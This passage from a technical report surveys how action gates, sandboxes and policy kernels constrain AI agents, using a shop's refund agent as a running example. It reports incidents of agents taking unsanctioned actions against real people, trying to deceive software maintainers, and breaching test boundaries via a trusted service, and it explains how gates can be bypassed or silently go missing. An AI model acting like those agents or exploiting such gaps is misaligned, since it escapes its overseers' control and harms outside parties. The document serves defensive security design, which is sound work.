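| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the hidden-tool tasks, a decider that reads only text cannot tell a dangerous command from its safe twin, because the two look identical. Being stricter does not help, because it also blocks safe commands. In a test without the report of effects, Caper's own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

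This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison of deciders, but it favours Caper. The researchers built the hidden-tool tasks around the weakness Caper addresses. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results are not an exact measure of Anthropic's product. They ran each task once, and no attacker adapted to Caper, for example by writing code that does nothing harmful while it is monitored.

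Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about 2 cents per task, nearly the same as an approver without the report. The larger constraint is that Caper can undo changes only inside its container, so the shop could use it for scripts that tidy order logs but not for refunds.

### Harm from permitted actions

A gate can also let harm through because its policy permits the action. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing agents on a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to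 deceive its maintainers. One maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

No agent escaped its sandbox, and the virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The assumption that agents with open internet access would use it only for the test was wrong.

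Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figure doesn't reliably indicate how often this would happen elsewhere. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

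AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. So a policy can become too loose without anyone changing it, because a more capable agent can do more with the same permission.

AISI could have given the agents less access in several ways. If it had copied the necessary tools into the test environment beforehand and cut the connection, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone. Restricting downloads to a list of approved sites would have been less work but less protective, since the agents could have posted messages on some of those sites. A proxy that allowed downloads and blocked uploads, posts and new accounts would have stopped the agents from contacting people through those sites. The proxy would have had to decrypt the traffic, and an agent could still have hidden some data in its download requests.

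Each of these controls has drawbacks. AISI wants to know what a capable attacker could do, and real attackers can use the whole internet. If an agent fails because a tool is missing from the list, the evaluators may conclude that the model lacks the skill and underestimate the danger. Someone also has to predict what the agent will need, the same kind of guess that makes Sapien fail some of its tasks. AISI seems to think the controls are worth having despite these drawbacks. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, is now building them into its simulated networks, and will require a positive reason for granting any internet access.

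## Verification: finding out whether a gate can be bypassed

AISI knew that its agents had open internet access, but an operator can mistakenly believe that a gate controls every action. When the shop says that its agent cannot issue a refund above $100 without an employee's approval, it makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How it could be false | What would support it |
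|---|---|---|
| The gate decides correctly | The code treats a missing answer as approval | Proofs and tests of the decision code |
| No other path leads to the refund | The shell can read a working payments key | A search for routes and credentials, with attempts to use them |
| The gate is running in this deployment | An update removed it, or it failed to start | Checks on the live system, repeated after every change |

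A proof about code stays true until someone changes the code, but the other claims depend on keys, network rules and settings, which employees may change every week.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel built the Unfireable Safety Kernel, a separate program that permits or refuses an agent's actions, and their design addresses all three claims. They require four properties:

- The control runs in its own process. The agent can read its interface but cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
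- The control checks every consequential action beforehand and is on the only path to it.
- Both individual requests and the system as a whole fail closed.
- Every allowed action adds an entry to a signed log that outsiders can verify, and the control does not hold one of the signing keys.

They don't claim that any of these properties is new, only that nobody had applied all four together to AI agents.

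Four checkpoints stand between the agent and an action, and any of them can deny it. A web server stops requests that would otherwise skip the application, the application checks each request to a protected function, a hook checks each tool where the code calls it, and a client library refuses locally if the kernel has stopped responding. For the shop, a mistake in one checkpoint would leave the other three in place. But all four are on the same route, so a shell with its own payments key would bypass them all.

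The agent will not start or take consequential actions without the kernel, so an attacker who disables the kernel disables the agent too. This rule ensures that a kernel is responding, but not that the agent's actions go through it. To check that they do, Dobrin and Chmiel make the build fail if a checkpoint is missing, and they run a background program that looks for allowed actions that skipped one. The program also compares the running kernel's fingerprint with one the operator has signed.

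The kernel signs each log entry with its own key, and the chain of entries is also signed with the operator's key, which the kernel never holds. If an attacker took over the kernel and made it approve everything, an outsider with the policy and the requests could recompute the decisions and find the false approvals, but the shop would already have paid the refunds. A refund that the agent made through the shell would not appear in the log at all. The shop could find it by comparing the log with the payments service's own records. A refund that appears only in the service's records means there is another path or the log is incomplete.

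A separate Python program holds the part of the policy that has to change while the kernel is running. In that program, an empty list of patterns means "allow everything for this path". Dobrin and Chmiel treat this as a privileged setting and limit who can change the lists, but it is still the kind of permissive default that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

### What the proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel proved that the gate fails closed in two ways. They first used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, on a simplified model of the gate. In words, the theorem is:

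```
if    the gate lets an action through, and
      the gate is configured to fail closed
then  the kernel answered "allow", and
      no communication error occurred
```

Z3 searched for a state in which the theorem's "if" part was true and its "then" part was false. It found none, so the theorem holds for every state of the model. Another check confirmed that the model could represent a gate that fails open. This ruled out the possibility that the theorem was true only because the model could not represent that failure.

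The theorem assumes that the gate is configured to fail closed, so the shop would still have to check how its own copy is configured.

A model can also differ from the program it represents. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code against every possible input within set bounds, on a function from the software itself. The function belongs to a circuit breaker in the client library, which stops sending requests to a kernel that keeps failing. Kani confirmed these limits on when a request may go ahead:

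| State of the breaker | When the client may contact the kernel |
|---|---|
| Closed (normal operation) | At any time |
| Open (the kernel has been failing) | Only after a waiting period |
| Half-open (testing whether the kernel has recovered) | Only if no other test request is under way |

The function takes one of three states and two yes-or-no values, so it has only 12 possible inputs. Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote an ordinary test that tries all 12. The proof is sound, but it covers only whether the client may contact the kernel at a given moment, not whether the kernel's answer follows the policy. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they have tested, but not proved, the code that evaluates policies, signs permissions and maintains the log.

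The proof also takes the two yes-or-no values as given. Other code computes them from a clock and a lock, and Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet confirmed that the breaker tracks the kernel's state accurately under heavy load. With 20 simultaneous requests to the kernel, the slowest 1% took about half a second or more, and performance worsened in a brief run with 100.

They write that the two proofs together "discharge the central safety claim of the paper", and they distinguish their product from its rivals by saying that the agent cannot avoid the kernel. The proofs establish that the kernel fails closed, but neither considers whether the agent has a route around it, which depends on the deployment.

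Even well-tested decision code can behave differently once it is in use. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote the kernel in Python and later rewrote it in Rust. They sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and got identical results, apart from four fields, such as timestamps, that they expected to differ. This showed that the Rust version matched the Python one, but the test would have missed a mistake present in both. After deployment, they began a daily comparison against the live system. The first run found nine differences that an earlier, sampled check had missed, including differences in decisions. They sort these differences into categories ranging from outdated test data to errors in the Rust code.

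### The trials

Dobrin and Chmiel also tested the kernel with an adversary built to escape it. The kernel controlled ARYA Labs' world model, a program that can propose and apply changes to its own components. They used a replica of the production system to avoid exposing confidential data. The adversary could forge approvals, reuse old ones and create its own signing keys.

| Trial | Requests | Result |
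|---|---|---|
| Decision function in a single process | 100 | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 | No bypass |
| Self-modification at full autonomy | 1,000 | All 704 changes to the protected core refused, 296 harmless changes allowed |
| Self-modification with the kill switch on | 300 | All refused, including 91 harmless changes |

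The first three rows total 6,240 authorization round-trips, each a request for permission and an answer. The protected core included the policy, the limits on autonomy and the kernel itself. The 296 permitted changes matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. The last row confirms that the kill switch stops all changes, even those that look harmless.

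The makers tested their own product against an adversary they designed. They have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it, and nobody can reproduce the tests from the public code alone.

The world model is also deterministic and is not a language-model agent. A language-model agent with a shell might find a forgotten credential or an unprotected tool and act without requesting the kernel's permission. In the trials with the self-modifying system, every attempt went through the kernel. The results therefore show which requests the gate allows or blocks, but could not have revealed a way around it. The same is true of Fokou's test of Parallax, in which he sent harmful calls straight to the checker.

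Dobrin and Chmiel assumed but did not test that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the environment of the policy program. They also recorded the kernel's decisions without confirming that permitted changes took effect. A stronger trial would compare the protected files before and after the 704 refusals, so that a change made by any route would show up.

### What zero failures can show

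A run without failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
          ≈ 3/n
```

The bound is about 0.048% for 6,240 trials, or one failure in roughly 2,100 requests, and about 0.42% for the 704 attempts on the protected core. Even at a rate of 0.048%, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once.

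The calculation also assumes that each request provides new information. Repeating a request to a deterministic gate provides none, because the result is always the same. The 100 requests in the smallest trial fell into eight classes of attack. If the outcome depended only on the class, the effective sample size was eight and the upper bound would be about 31%, though the true rate may still be zero. For forged signatures, the best evidence is the strength of the cryptography, because an attacker would need far more than 6,240 guesses to find a valid signature.

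The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers choose their requests. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and human attackers got past them all. Sophos contrasts those defences with designs that separate the model from the decision, so the result does not mean that attackers could also get past the kernel. But if the shop had left a payments key where the shell could read it, the kernel's 6,240 refusals would not measure the shop's risk. Dobrin and Chmiel describe their count as evidence about the attacks they tested, "not a completeness proof".

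### Gates that go missing

A gate can pass every test and still not be running when an agent acts. GitLab, a software development platform, lets agents run automated tasks, called "flows", on machines called runners. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that a flow runs without the sandbox if the sandbox software is missing or cannot start. The job's log then contains a warning, and the administrator's network rules do not apply. The settings page could therefore list a few approved sites while the agent could contact any address the runner can reach.

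Administrators can now require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable. A project's own configuration file cannot turn this requirement off. But the requirement only checks for the sandbox's command, and a project with its own software image or setup script controls which program that command runs. GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for those projects. For jobs that may run without a sandbox, it recommends restricting outgoing traffic where they run, for example with a firewall on the runner, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

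Even a working sandbox leaves another gap, because the setup script runs outside it and has access tokens belonging to the user who started the flow, according to GitLab's *Security considerations*. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can influence what that script does, so the file needs as much protection as the gate's own settings.

Failing open has the benefit of keeping the service available. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default configuration prevented flows from starting in new projects when the sandbox was on, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). The sandbox's proxy did not support a type of connection the flows needed. A company that requires the sandbox has to accept occasional outages like this one, or its employees will be tempted to switch the sandbox off.

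Central rules can also miss some of the programs that employees use. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, comes in several versions. Companies can use a single settings file to stop developers from bypassing its approval prompts. In July 2026, GitHub extended this file to the Copilot app and cloud agent, which it had not covered before, and told administrators that their governance is only as strong as it is on the product it covers least (GitHub, 2026).

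Client support also varies by setting, and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* lists it separately for each one. The reference also ranks four sources of settings that can override one another. An administrator therefore has to know which client an employee is using, whether it supports the rule and whether a higher-ranking source has replaced the rule. A validator could catch a misspelled rule in the settings file, but it would not detect that a client never reads the file.

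GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* advises testing new settings on a small group of devices first. In a useful pilot, someone would try the forbidden action on each client, because the settings file only records what the administrator intended.

Updates can make an earlier test obsolete. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a framework that runs Claude Code in a sandbox but exempts some commands. The framework pins the versions of two sandbox components but lets Claude Code follow the latest release, subject to a minimum version. A test of the whole boundary last month may therefore have covered a different version of Claude Code from the one now running.

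The shop could repeat its most important test whenever the agent starts, much as Parallax tries several forbidden actions at launch. A small program could use a test account to request a $101 refund without approval, first through the gate and then directly from the agent's shell. If either request succeeds, the agent should not start.

### A scale for sandbox strength

Buyers also need a way to compare products that all claim to be sandboxed. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* rates the strength of seven layers of protection separately, each from 0 to 4: isolation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and audit. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels.

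| Score | Level | Definition | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Full access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's process can ignore or undo the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The process cannot avoid the limit from inside, but an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic automatically |
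| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A filter in the kernel |
| 4 | Structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

"Structural" has a narrower meaning here than in "structural enforcement", which also covers gates that would score 2 or 3.

The scale is most useful for separating level 1, where the agent can ignore a limit, from the higher levels, where it cannot. Scoring each layer also shows where protection is uneven. E2B, which runs agents in virtual machines, scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials. georgebuilds says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

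However, the published scores don't always match the guide's rules. The guide limits any layer with an escape hatch to 1, yet Claude Code scores 3 for both files and network, although by default it can ask to rerun a failed command outside its sandbox. A stricter configuration might justify the 3, but a single score per product can't show the difference. E2B scores 1 for credentials because the agent can read them freely, which is a 0 in the guide's table.

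The method for combining products is a larger problem. It takes the highest score at each layer, which is reasonable if every action has to pass through both products. If an agent can choose between two routes, the weaker one determines what it can do. For a particular effect, a better rule would be:

```
strength of a path   = the strongest gate on it
strength of a system = the weakest path to the effect
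```

Suppose the shop's refund gate scores 2, but the shell can use the payments key with no check. The system's strength against unauthorized refunds is then 0, not 2.

The scale also suits files and networks better than decisions about refunds. A policy engine scores 2 for control over actions, and a design in which the agent can only submit proposals scores 3. Human approval gets no score because the person, rather than the sandbox, provides the control. The shop's gate has all three, so its score is unclear.

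The guide warns that scores based on documentation and source code are preliminary and are not a security audit. Scores of 3 or more should ideally come from attempts to bypass the sandbox. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, reports that nearly all the scores for the first 26 products came from documentation. The project provides a probe that users can run against a real sandbox. The article also notes that the scale does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person or what happens after containment fails.

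### When a trusted component becomes a path

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a trusted service to get past the boundary of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The deletion test for other paths would not reveal this weakness, because deleting the trusted service also removes the path. The test assumes that each gate does only what it is meant to do. To cover faulty gates, the shop should also ask what the agent could reach if it took control of each trusted component.

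For example, the shop's credential broker may hold a payments key with no limit and have open internet access. An agent that used a flaw to take over the broker could make any payment and send data anywhere. If the shop capped the key at $100 and let the broker connect only to the payments service, the same flaw would do much less damage. Keeping the checking mechanism small, as Anderson demanded, makes a flaw less likely, and restricting the mechanism's powers reduces the harm if someone finds one.

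The trusted computing base can also be much larger than the part proved correct. For the Unfireable Safety Kernel, it includes the kernel, the policy program, the host machine and the operator's keys, and the deployment has to route every action through the checkpoints. Dobrin and Chmiel chose Rust partly because an attacker inside a running Python program can replace its code. The policy program is still in Python, though it runs separately and limits the changes it accepts. A flaw in the policy program could lead the kernel to approve the wrong action without contradicting either proof.

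### Counting the effects that remain possible

Most tests of agents count the bad actions that occur. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, even if an agent caused none of them during the test.

Suppose the shop tries three versions of its system on 1,000 test emails, and none of them pays an unauthorized refund.

| Version | Unauthorized refunds observed | Can the agent still refund $5,000 without approval? |
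|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt and a key with no limit | 0 | Yes |
| A gate on the refund tool, with the key readable from the shell | 0 | Yes |
| A gate that alone can use the key | 0 | No, if the gate works correctly |

The middle column makes all three versions look equally safe. The last column shows that only the third prevents the $5,000 refund, and the shop could fill it in without running the model at all:

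1. List the effects to prevent, such as a refund above $100 without approval, a payment to an unknown account or a change to the gate's settings.
2. List every tool, credential and network route available to the agent's process.
3. On a test copy of the system, use each of these to attempt each effect, on the assumption that the model may output anything.
4. Read the result from the payments service or the files themselves, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

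The tests should continue after permissions change. Zhou and Zhang note that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, that stored results can remain available after access to their source ends, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome was unknown. The shop should withdraw an employee's approval while a refund is pending and check whether the refund is still paid.

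The worst possible loss is often a better measure than a raw count of possible effects, because the count depends on whether refunds of $101 and $5,000 are treated as one effect or two. A system that blocks everything would get a perfect score on either measure, so the shop should also report how many legitimate refunds still go through.

Observed behaviour is still the main evidence about harm from actions that the policy has to permit. The shop wants its agent to pay small refunds, so it cannot rule out an undeserved $40 payment. It can only measure how often the model makes that mistake and how well the model resists attempts to cause it.

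The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out any path the testers fail to find. An outside team may find paths the designers missed, and the shop can keep looking after launch by comparing the payments service's records with the gate's log.
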